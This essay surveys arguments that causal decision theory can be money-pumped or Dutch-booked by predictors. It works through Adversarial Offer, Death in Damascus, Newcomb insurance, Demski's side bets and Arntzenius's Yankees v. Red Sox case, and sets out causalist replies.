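The trouble that such bets cause for CDT goes back to Death in Damascus, a case that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death the next day. Death will wait in either Damascus or Aleppo, and chose the city weeks ago by predicting where the man would be. If the man is in the other city, he lives. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, sets the value of living at 100 and of dying at 0. An agent following CDT then calculates:

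Stay in Damascus: 100 × Pr(Death is in Aleppo)

Flee to Aleppo: 100 × Pr(Death is in Damascus)

Suppose the man is at first 80% sure that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying in Damascus is worth 80 and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 20. Once he decides to stay, he has evidence that Death predicted this, and Aleppo looks safer. If he then decides to flee, Damascus looks safer. Whichever city he picks, he will wish he had picked the other. An EDT agent that thinks Death never errs values both options at 0, so it has no reason to change its mind.

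The man can stop wavering only when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. He then values each option at 50, even though he believes Death is never wrong. A bookmaker can make money from the difference between that 50 and the 0 the man would expect if he took his own choice into account.

### Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how a seller can profit from this instability. In its Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his expected profit, and for now he has no coin or other random device that she cannot predict.

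| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so his expected profit is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An agent following EDT therefore buys nothing, and so does one following FDT.

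An agent following CDT buys a box. Let p1, p2 and p0 be its credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. These add up to 1. Each box contains money unless the seller predicted that the buyer would choose it, so

Pr(money in box 1) = p0 + p2

Pr(money in box 2) = p0 + p1.

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A buyer who follows CDT does not revise them in light of his own choice. He therefore values at least one box at

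1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and prefers it to walking away. For example, if he has a credence of 0.6 that she predicted box 1, 0.3 that she predicted box 2 and 0.1 that she predicted neither, he values box 1 at $0.20 and box 2 at $1.10. He buys box 2. Having paid, he sees that she probably foresaw this, and that he has spent a dollar on a box with expected contents of 75 cents. He could have predicted this regret as well.

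In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that Omega had already left box B empty and that he took all the money available. The buyer here has no such excuse, because he could have kept his dollar. The case is also harder to dismiss as far-fetched, since anyone who can predict a follower of CDT has a financial motive to sell him boxes, whereas nobody has an obvious reason to give millions to one-boxers.

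The seller only has to predict slightly better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts X dollars in a box instead of $3. The buyer values the better box at X/2 − 1 or more, so he is sure to buy if X is above $2. His true expected profit is (1/2 − ε)X − 1, which is negative if X is below $2/(1 − 2ε). The seller therefore profits on average from any X between these limits. At an accuracy of 51%, the limits are $2 and about $2.04, and a seller who uses $2.02 makes about a cent per sale on average. If she charged $1,000 a box and scaled up the contents to match, she would make $10.20.

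### Paying to avoid the offer

A defender of CDT might object that the buyer's loss is only an expected loss, and that the dispute between the theories is about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a sure loss, by adding an offer before the sale. It would be simpler to let the buyer return the box for a small fee, which he will want to do as soon as he has paid for it, but he may not buy the box if he foresees the return.

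The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not offer them if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He can avoid any loss by refusing on both days.

A buyer who follows CDT pays to avoid the appointment. On Monday, he can only forecast his Tuesday choice. He expects to buy a box that will be empty with probability 0.75, so he values keeping the appointment at −$0.25, whereas paying costs him only $0.20. The seller makes the same forecast and would rather he didn't pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem seems to be the purchase he expects to make.

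This does not break the rule that a bookmaker may not know more than the bettor. A third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so the seller would know no more about their contents than the buyer. The buyer also pays despite knowing all the rules of the game in advance.

Some defenders of CDT would judge the two days separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a common view is that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice is, because an agent directly controls only its current choice. CDT is also inconsistent over time in Newcomb's problem, where an agent would pay to bind itself to one-boxing before Omega studies it, but takes both boxes afterwards. Few philosophers regard that as a decisive objection, since the agent loses its influence over box B in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that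 nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new. He changes his valuation only because a future choice has become a present one. Losing money this way may or may not prove him irrational, but judging each choice separately does not justify the Tuesday sale, which has a negative expected value by itself.

### Unpredictable buyers and coins

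The seller cannot profit from a buyer she cannot predict, so one defence is to deny that she can predict him. But she only needs to do better than chance, so he has to be completely unpredictable, and people generally are not. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by learning from its opponents' past moves. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is even easier to predict, because anyone with its source code can run it and see which box it buys. If following CDT required being unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT.

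The buyer could instead toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller expects him to buy box 1 and fills only box 2, a fair coin that she cannot predict gives him an even chance of $3 and an expected profit of $0.50. But under CDT, he has no reason to prefer the coin, because he values the toss at the average of his values for the two boxes, which cannot exceed his value for the better one. He is willing to toss only if he values the boxes equally, and even then he may break the tie alphabetically instead. If the seller always leaves an extra cent in box 1, he may not value them equally.

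The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes the same point more starkly in a case from 2014, Dicing with Death. A merchant in Damascus offers the man, for a small fee, the toss of a coin that even Death cannot predict, to decide which city he goes to. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the values with survival worth 10. If q is the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo, and Δ is the fee, they are:

Stay in Damascus: 10q

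Go to Aleppo: 10(1 − q)

Pay for the coin: 5 − Δ

One of the first two values is always at least 5, so an agent following CDT never pays, however small the fee. If Death correctly predicts 99% of those who choose for themselves, 1% of them survive, compared with half of those who use the coin.

Lu defends the refusal. He argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, and that the intuition in favour of paying weakens once we have an explanation. Solomon argues that even a free coin is no improvement. If a man chooses Aleppo with a credence of 0.5 that he will die there, his chance of dying is 1 if Death is there and 0 if not. The coin would replace either chance with 0.5, so it is as likely to hurt him as to help him. This is correct if Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as not, but Death's record suggests that he is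 probably there if the man has chosen it.

A buyer who is willing to toss a coin to choose a box can still lose money. The seller could leave both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but that alone may not earn her anything, since a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will keep his dollar. But suppose she watches him and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose, so a buyer who follows CDT picks a box without tossing, and the seller again makes 25 cents a sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a more advanced seller who can detect the brain activity of someone silently reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They see no reason to think this is less realistic than predicting a deliberate choice.

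### Ratifiable acts

Many causal decision theorists think an agent should not act on credences that its own decision will overturn. They look for a ratifiable act, one that CDT still ranks best once the agent is sure of performing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT into line with CDT, and others later adapted it for CDT. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, since CDT prefers it whatever the agent's credences.

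Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable act. If the buyer is sure that he will buy box 1, box 2 has at least a 75% chance of containing money and is worth at least $1.25, so he would rather buy it. By the same reasoning, he would rather buy box 1 if he is sure that he will buy box 2. If he is sure that he will buy neither, each box is worth at least $1.25, so he would rather buy one.

Solomon favours a more gradual version of the idea, which Brian Skyrms, James Joyce and others developed. The agent calculates the value of each act, becomes slightly more confident that it will perform the best one, updates its credences about the prediction accordingly, and repeats this until its credences stop changing. In Death in Damascus, it ends up with a credence of 0.5 in each city. In Adversarial Offer, at least one box always seems worth $0.50 or more, so the buyer's credence that he will walk away falls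 to zero. He ends up undecided between the boxes, and whether he makes or loses money depends on whether the seller can foresee how he will break the tie.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies directly to Oesterheld and Conitzer. On the form of CDT he prefers, an act is permissible only if it maximises expected utility given that the agent chooses it. No act here meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and so has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. An EDT agent buys nothing and does worse.

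If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, there is no stable state for the buyer to remain in. Schwarz says buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, which would solve the problem. But his condition also rules out buying nothing, so this preference needs some other justification. He also considers the view that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option here. On that view, someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday. Schwarz is unsure how bad this would be, but he denies that CDT would have approved both choices that lead to the loss.

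He finds a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling, because the losing act in it is ratifiable. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has forecast both choices and has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one after that.

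Suppose the agent has taken box A. If it expects to switch to B, then B probably contains $0 and A probably contains a debt of $100. Switching would leave it with −$60, and staying would leave it with −$100. If it expects to stay with A, then A probably contains $0 and B probably contains $100, so switching would leave it with $40 and staying would leave it with nothing. Switching is $40 better in both cases, so agents following CDT switch, and if the predictor never errs, they lose $60 every time. Agents following EDT keep their first box and break even.

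Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a debt of $100 in an agent's first box if she expects the agent to switch, and $0 if she expects the agent to stay, so the set-up favours agents who follow EDT. But he admits it seems odd to pay $60 to exchange one box for another when the original three were all on a par.

Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gallow and David Barnett, ranks acts by how close they come to being ratifiable. For a choice between two acts A and B, they score A by subtracting the value of B from the value of A, with both values calculated on the assumption that the agent will do A. They score B the same way, assuming the agent will do B, and prefer the act with the higher score. Suppose the seller offers only one box, with $3 inside if she predicted that the buyer would decline. Given that he buys, buying is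 worth −$0.25 and declining $0, so buying scores −$0.25. Given that he declines, declining is worth $0 and buying $1.25, so declining scores −$1.25. Buying has the higher score, so he buys and loses an average of 25 cents.

### Choosing a policy in advance

The buyer loses $0.20 on Monday because he expects to do something on Tuesday that he already considers a bad deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider policy-CDT, a modification of CDT that tells him to carry out on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He compares four policies: pay the $0.20, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is $0.20 better than paying, so he never pays. However, the seller had already filled the boxes by Monday, and one of them still seems worth at least $0.50, so he commits to buying it and loses $0.25 on average.

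Policy-CDT also needs a definition of "in advance". Suppose it means just before the agent's first decision in the story. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans its brain. On Saturday, it faces Newcomb's problem, with box B filled according to Friday's scan. A commitment on Thursday to take one box would have caused the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B, so policy-CDT recommends one-boxing on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision is on Saturday, when it can no longer influence the scan, so policy-CDT recommends two-boxing. But whether the agent should one-box surely does not depend on whether it had an unrelated decision to make on Thursday.

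A similar difficulty arises if the Monday offer goes to the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account and also follows CDT. She pays $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes, and the couple lose as much as he would have lost alone. It isn't clear whether policy-CDT should treat their two choices as parts of one policy.

The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised the Frustrater, a relative of Adversarial Offer that leads to the same kind of problem. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, or box A, or box B. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so an agent following CDT values at least one of them at $50 or more and takes a box instead of the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and her errors are split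 evenly between the other two options, the box the agent takes contains $7.50 on average.

In a later paper, Spencer added a choice before the agent meets the Frustrater. The agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. An agent that expects to follow CDT in the second room expects to do badly there, so it takes the $35, even though the second room offers a guaranteed $40. Spencer argues that a rational agent should never accept a guaranteed sum when it could have a choice that includes a larger guaranteed sum.

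Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, offers a causalist repair. The problem arises because agents who follow CDT value their present acts in one way and their future acts in another. Rothfus formulates a version of CDT that values both in the same way, and it satisfies Spencer's principle in the case of the two rooms. But Rothfus shows that valuing both in the same way is not enough to satisfy the principle in every case.

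### Imprecise credences and risk aversion

A buyer who has no idea which box the seller predicted might use a range of probability distributions instead of exact credences. The range would include one distribution on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and he would judge each option by its worst distribution. If the worst case for each box is a 25% chance of containing money, he values each at −$0.25 and buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better on every distribution.

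Oesterheld and Conitzer are most sympathetic to this repair. But some philosophers argue that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, such as a bet that a box is full and a bet that it is empty. The two boxes are roughly complementary, since whenever one is empty the other is full. The repair also works only if the buyer considers a wide enough range of probability distributions. If every distribution he considers gives a particular box more than a one-in-three chance of containing money, which is his break-even point, he buys it.

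Solomon explains the appeal of the envelope in the Frustrater by risk aversion. He uses a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to its chances of doing better. In his example, the agent squares these chances, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. Suppose that it has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected it to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. It then values each box at

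$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25,

and prefers the envelope. If it also updates as it deliberates, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, it ends up about 85% sure that it will take the envelope. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater is no new threat to CDT. Causalists who accept risk aversion can take the envelope, and those who think risk aversion irrational can dismiss the temptation to take it.

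The same attitude to risk helps the buyer much less in Adversarial Offer. If he thinks each box has a 50% chance of containing money, he values it at −$1 + $3 × 0.5² = −$0.25 and declines. But as he becomes confident that he will decline, he concludes that both boxes probably contain money, and he wants to buy again. He is indifferent only when each box has about a 58% chance of containing money. If the seller is right 75% of the time and her errors are evenly split, this happens when he is about 95% sure that he will buy a box, so a seller who can predict which box he will buy still makes a profit.

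Repairs like these may require causalists to give up more than they want to. The sure-thing principle concerns events that an agent's choice doesn't causally influence. If two acts are equally good when such an event doesn't happen, the agent should rank them by how they compare when it does. Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle, but Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that, given some minimal assumptions, any theory that satisfies it leads to unstable decisions. Buchak's theory violates the principle by design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. If they are right, a causalist who fixes Adversarial Offer may lose the original reason for taking both boxes.

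### Demski's Dutch book

Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, showed in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) how to exploit the same gap with side bets. The man in Damascus may combine either choice of city with a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. Following CDT, he gives himself a 50% chance of survival and values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so he accepts. Right after he acts, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 units in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now sure that Death has found him, so he expects never to pay the 3 and accepts again. Together, the two bets lose him 0.5 units whether he lives or dies. He can foresee this loss, but the second offer will come whether or not he takes the first bet, so he still counts the first bet as a gain when he chooses.

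One commenter, Diffractor, doubted that this would work outside Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent prefers the left-hand path, and if it goes right, a cosmic ray has almost certainly disrupted its reasoning. Going right is therefore strong evidence of a harmful ray, but does not cause one. If a bookmaker offers a bet large enough to make going right attractive, the agent may go right deliberately, and doing so is no longer evidence of a ray. Demski replied by making the bets too small to affect the choice. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the agent will pay a millionth of a unit beforehand for a ticket that pays 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. While deciding, it reasons causally and will sell the ticket back for a tenth of that price.

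In 2020 Demski published a more general argument that uses this order of bets throughout. It applies to any act that the agent gives nonzero probability and that CDT and EDT value differently. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays off if the act's value turns out closer to EDT's estimate than to CDT's. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for half the price.

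Adversarial Offer can supply the numbers. Suppose the buyer is sure that he will buy one of the boxes and thinks each equally likely. By CDT's method box 1 is worth $0.50, and by EDT's −$0.25. The contract applies only if he buys box 1, and pays him $0.50 minus his profit on the box. He receives $1.50 if the box is empty and owes $1.50 if it is full. Beforehand, he thinks that if he buys box 1 it will be empty with probability 0.75, so he values the contract at

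0.5 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375.

He pays $0.30 for the contract. When he chooses a box, he treats box 1 as equally likely to be full or empty, so the contract is worthless to him if he buys that box. If he buys box 2, the contract is void. Either way, he is happy to sell it back for $0.15, so he loses $0.15 whichever box he buys and whatever is in it.

This bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two valuations and the agent's credence that it will perform the act, all of which the agent also knows. Unlike the seller, the bookmaker predicts nothing. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent gives the act a probability above zero just before deciding. The lower that probability, the less the bookmaker can take. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is safe, because CDT and EDT agree about the value of two-boxing and the agent would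 pay nothing for a contract on one-boxing. Demski thinks realistic agents are rarely so certain about what they will do.

The bets must also not change the agent's other credences. A contract that pays only if the agent performs an act could give the agent a reason to perform it, although very small stakes reduce this risk. The agent must also value the contract by its ordinary conditional credences before the decision, but by its causal expectations during the decision. A causalist could reply that CDT is a rule for choosing acts and does not change what anyone believes. Demski answers that selling the contract back is part of the act, so an agent following CDT has to evaluate the sale causally.

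He concludes that CDT should give the same expectations as EDT for any act that the agent might really perform, not that everyone should switch to EDT. He uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, including theories that treat a prediction as depending on the agent's decision. His conclusion would rule out two-boxing for an agent that assigns a real chance to one-boxing and trusts Omega's accuracy.

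### Betting on the past

Ahmed has shown that a similar bet can work without a predictor or a second transaction. In his example, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It must raise its arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that the arm will stay down.

| | The past guarantees that the arm stays down | The past does not guarantee this |
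|---|---|---|
| Raises arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keeps arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

The state of the universe yesterday plays the same role here as a perfect predictor's forecast. The agent cannot influence the past, and raising its arm is $9 better in each column, so an agent following CDT raises it. But if the arm goes up, the past cannot have guaranteed that it would stay down, so the agent loses $1. It would have won $1 by keeping its arm down.

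Causalists have responded to this kind of case in different ways. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related dilemma from Adam Elga. Her defence relies on how an agent's assessment of its options can shift as it becomes more confident about which one it will choose. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, changes the theory instead. On his account, an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its act, follow CDT on the opposite assumption, and weight the two results by its credence in each assumption. An agent that is certain of determinism therefore keeps its arm down and wins the dollar. Kment leaves cases like the Frustrater to future work.

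## Should an agent bet on whether the prediction about it is right?

Ahmed also devised a problem in which the agent bets openly on Omega's accuracy. In Newcomb insurance, from his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the agent first faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if Omega predicted one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet either that Omega was right, to win $25 or lose $75, or that Omega was wrong, to win $75 or lose $25. Both bets are fair if Omega is right 75% of the time, and the agent knows that Omega is right more often than that.

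*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the totals for each combination. The last column gives the average payoff if Omega is right 90% of the time.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that Omega was right | $125 | −$75 | $105 |
| One box, bet that Omega was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that Omega was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
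| Both boxes, bet that Omega was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$5 |

In the two middle rows, the bet cancels the uncertainty about the box, which explains the name "insurance". An agent following EDT takes one box and bets that Omega was right, and gets $105 on average. An agent following FDT or UDT does the same, because the prediction depends on its decision.

An agent following CDT that decides step by step can work backwards from the bet. Once it has chosen its boxes, it will be 90% sure that Omega foresaw the choice, so betting on Omega will be worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15. It therefore knows from the start that it will bet on Omega. Let p be its credence that Omega predicted one-boxing. The values at the first step are:

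One box: $125p − $75(1 − p) = $200p − $75

Both boxes: $25

The agent takes one box if its probability p that Omega predicted one-boxing is above 1/2, and both if p is below. Either choice then confirms the belief that led to it, so the agent's first impression of what Omega predicted determines what it chooses.

If the same agent plans both steps together, it reaches the opposite view of the bet. Whatever Omega predicted, taking both boxes and betting against Omega pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on Omega, and taking one box and betting against Omega pays $50 more than taking both and betting on Omega. The planner therefore rejects both plans that bet on Omega, by the same reasoning that leads it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It must then choose between a certain $75 with one box and $200p − $25 with both. Leaning towards both boxes lowers p, which makes one box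 look better, while leaning towards one box raises p, which makes both look better. Even if the planner could settle on a plan, it would want to change its bet at the second step.

Ahmed also considers a "myopic" agent that picks the best whole plan, takes the first step and then reconsiders. If its p is 0.8, taking both boxes and betting against Omega seems to be worth $135, so it takes both boxes. It then decides that Omega probably foresaw this, bets on Omega and collects $25.

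Ahmed criticizes a common argument for two-boxing, that a one-boxer knows it could have made $1,000 more. In Newcomb insurance, an agent that follows CDT step by step knows that a different pair of acts would have paid $50 more. An agent following EDT knows this too, so the complaint does not favour either theory. The complaint is also strange here, because agents that bet on Omega make $30 more on average than agents that take the same number of boxes and bet against it.

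The loss can also be certain. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes Ahmed's version with a lesion in place of a predictor. Smoking is worth 1 to people without the lesion and −1 to people with it, and not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. Over three quarters of smokers have the lesion, and over three quarters of non-smokers don't. After choosing, the agent may bet that it fits this pattern, meaning that it has the lesion if it smokes and lacks it if it doesn't. The bet wins 0.5 if the agent is right and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. An agent following CDT that thinks it probably has the lesion, and foresees taking the bet, will smoke. It then loses 0.5 whether it has the lesion (−1 + 0.5) or not (1 − 1.5), when it could have had 0 by neither smoking nor betting. These are the payoffs of Newcomb insurance with $75 subtracted and the result divided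 by 100.

### Controlling one step at a time

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Suppose Omega predicted one-boxing, and the agent takes one box, bets on Omega and gets $125. It would have got $25 by changing only its choice of boxes, $75 by changing only its bet, and $175 by changing both, but it could never change both at once. Schwarz compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player can bring about the outcome that requires both to act differently.

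Schwarz admits it is still puzzling that CDT gives different advice when the agent makes both choices at once, since the agent learns nothing relevant between the two steps and its desires stay the same. He accepts this result because an agent that makes both choices at once controls both. If the agent could choose a whole plan, he thinks it would have to remain undecided, with an expected payoff of $75. If it decides step by step, it has more than one stable option, and on the form of CDT he prefers, it should pick the best of them, which is to take one box and bet on Omega.

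This explains why the agent makes no mistake at either step. But a pause of a few seconds in which nothing happens can still reverse the theory's advice about a bet, which is awkward for a theory of rational choice.

### Could anyone run Newcomb insurance?

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends CDT by arguing that Newcomb insurance could never arise without fantastic technology, though he thinks Newcomb's problem itself could. A predictor could sort people into categories, perhaps by age or exam grades, find out what share of each category takes one box, and use those shares to predict what newcomers will do. Nobody could reuse these records for Newcomb insurance, because knowing about the bet will change some people's choices. Omega would need records of people who knew a bet was coming, and Neal expects many of them to waver.

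He imagines a participant who uses CDT to choose a whole plan and has no coin to toss. A display shows "1" or "2" for the number of boxes, and a button switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and a hidden timer then makes the current number final at a moment the participant cannot judge. Let q be his credence that he will end up with one box. If he trusts Omega's accuracy R, his credence that Omega predicted one-boxing is

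p = Rq + (1 − R)(1 − q).

He switches to "2" whenever p is above 1/2 and to "1" whenever it is below. Each switch moves p back towards 1/2, so he keeps pressing the button, and the final number is whichever one happens to be showing when the timer runs out.

From his point of view the result is random. If Omega cannot foresee it either, the choice is independent of the prediction, and Omega is right with probability

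pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p is 1/2, Omega's accuracy is 1/2 for every q, but the problem requires more than 0.75. Neal adds a version with $b in the transparent box, because CDT gives no reason to take an empty one. The participant's p then stays near 1/2 − b/200, and Omega's accuracy still cannot reach 75% for any b below 50. When b is above 50, the payoffs no longer have the structure that made the problem interesting. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, including idle ones, could predict when he will press the button.

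The algebra is correct, but it applies only to agents that waver, and Ahmed's objection was about an agent that decides step by step, which does not waver. In a footnote, Neal doubts that this agent's choice is stable, since a hasty first impression determines it. He does not pursue the doubt because he thinks the scenario is impossible anyway, but his argument for impossibility relies on participants who plan both steps together. He says that a problem meant to test CDT cannot exclude such people. However, if they are the only ones Omega cannot predict, someone could still run the problem for everyone else.

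The 75% threshold also depends on the payoffs, and Neal agrees that the organiser could change them. Suppose that a bet on Omega wins $45 or loses $55, and a bet against Omega wins $55 or loses $45. These bets are fair if Omega is 55% accurate, and each plan that bets on Omega is still worse than a plan that bets against it, by $10 instead of $50. Omega then needs to predict waverers only a little better than chance. People playing against the rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite were predictable enough for that, but the program could use their earlier moves, and Omega may meet a participant only once. An experiment could test whether last-minute button-pressing follows a pattern, but Neal gives no data on it. He suggests that his argument might extend to Adversarial Offer, where the seller also needs only a slight edge over chance.

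### Insurance against a simulation

Neal argues that CDT gives a sensible answer if Omega predicts by simulating the agent. The agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, thinks each equally likely, and wants the original to do well. Each instance chooses a plan. The table gives the original's payoff, averaged over the agent's two possible roles. "For" and "against" mean betting that Omega was right or wrong.

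| This instance's plan | Other: one box, for | Other: one box, against | Other: both, for | Other: both, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, for | $125 | $100 | −$25 | $50 |
| One box, against | $100 | $75 | $50 | $125 |
| Both, for | −$25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| Both, against | $50 | $125 | $0 | −$25 |

The agent expects the other instance to choose as it does. If it is sure that both will take one box and bet on Omega, that plan has the highest payoff in the first column, $125. No other plan is best once the agent expects the other instance to follow it too. The only ratifiable plan is therefore the one that EDT recommends, and no outcome in the table pays more.

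With money in the transparent box, the agent also needs a rule for choosing between stable states. If b is $40, there is a second stable state, worth $99.50, in which the agent is 65% likely to take one box and 35% likely to take both, and always bets against Omega. Neal tells the agent to prefer the stable state worth $125, which is reasonable, but if the agent is already in the other state, CDT ranks no act above what it is doing. Schwarz's preferred form of CDT needs the same extra rule. Neal also says the agent could no longer complain that it could have done better. That is true while the agent is unsure which instance it is. If it later learns it was the original, it can again say that taking both boxes and betting against Omega would have paid more. Neal doubts that a simulation could stay accurate while the agent is wavering, because tiny errors would grow.

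### Yankees v. Red Sox

Critics of CDT often ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, answers with a case in which agents who follow EDT predictably lose money and agents who follow CDT make money. Mary, who follows EDT, must bet on one team in each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of the games.

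| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Left to herself, Mary would bet on the Yankees. But before each bet, Omega, which here never errs about the games or about her bets, tells her whether she will win or lose it. If Omega says she will win, she can expect $1 from a bet on the Yankees and $2 from a bet on the Red Sox. If Omega says she will lose, she can expect to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. In both cases she bets on the Red Sox. An agent following CDT reasons that its bet does not affect the game, keeps its 0.9 credence in the Yankees and bets on them. Over 100 games, the two do as follows:

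| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$90 | 10 games, −$20 | +$70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$20 | 90 games, −$90 | −$70 |

Mary can foresee all this. If someone offered her earplugs before Omega spoke, she should pay up to $1.40 a game for them.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, raise two objections. One is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Once Mary has heard "you will win" or "you will lose", the relevant comparison is with other bets that followed the same announcement, and in either case the Red Sox bets do better. Bets on the Yankees do better overall only because people who make them hear "you will win" more often.

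In his book, Ahmed compares Mary to someone deciding whether to pay for a medical check-up on Monday. People who go for check-ups are much more likely to be ill that week, because most of them go when they already feel unwell. Someone who has been fainting all weekend should ignore the averages for the whole population and go, because they already have evidence that they are probably ill. Omega's announcement is supposed to have the same role as the fainting. One weakness of the comparison is that the announcement depends on how Mary would bet, while the fainting doesn't depend on whether the patient would see a doctor. If the Yankees are going to win, for example, Omega gives good news to an agent that always bets on them and bad news to Mary.

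Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that the reply takes EDT for granted. Ahmed judges a rule by the payoff an agent can expect at the moment of choice, given its evidence and its act, which is what EDT tells agents to maximise. Schwarz would instead compare agents who differ only in what they control, so the result of the game must be the same for each. He concedes that he has no neutral argument for his standard either.

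### What can Omega truthfully announce?

Ahmed and Price's other objection is that the story is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on when someone could coherently believe in influencing the past. A simpler test is whether Omega could always make a true announcement. Suppose an agent bets on the Yankees when told it will win its bet and on the Red Sox when told it will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false, because the agent would respond by betting on the team that makes it false. An agent with the opposite habit causes the same problem whenever the Yankees are going to win. Omega can be sure of having something true to say before every game only if the agent makes the same bet whatever it hears.

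Mary meets this condition. It is less clear that an agent following CDT does. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that such an agent has no credences about which bet it will make. He needs this assumption because, after an infallible announcement of "you will lose", the Yankees will win if and only if the agent bets on the Red Sox. An agent that is sure it will bet on the Yankees should therefore conclude that the Red Sox will win, and CDT then recommends betting on the Red Sox. Once the agent is sure it will bet on the Red Sox, it should conclude that the Yankees will win, and CDT recommends switching back.

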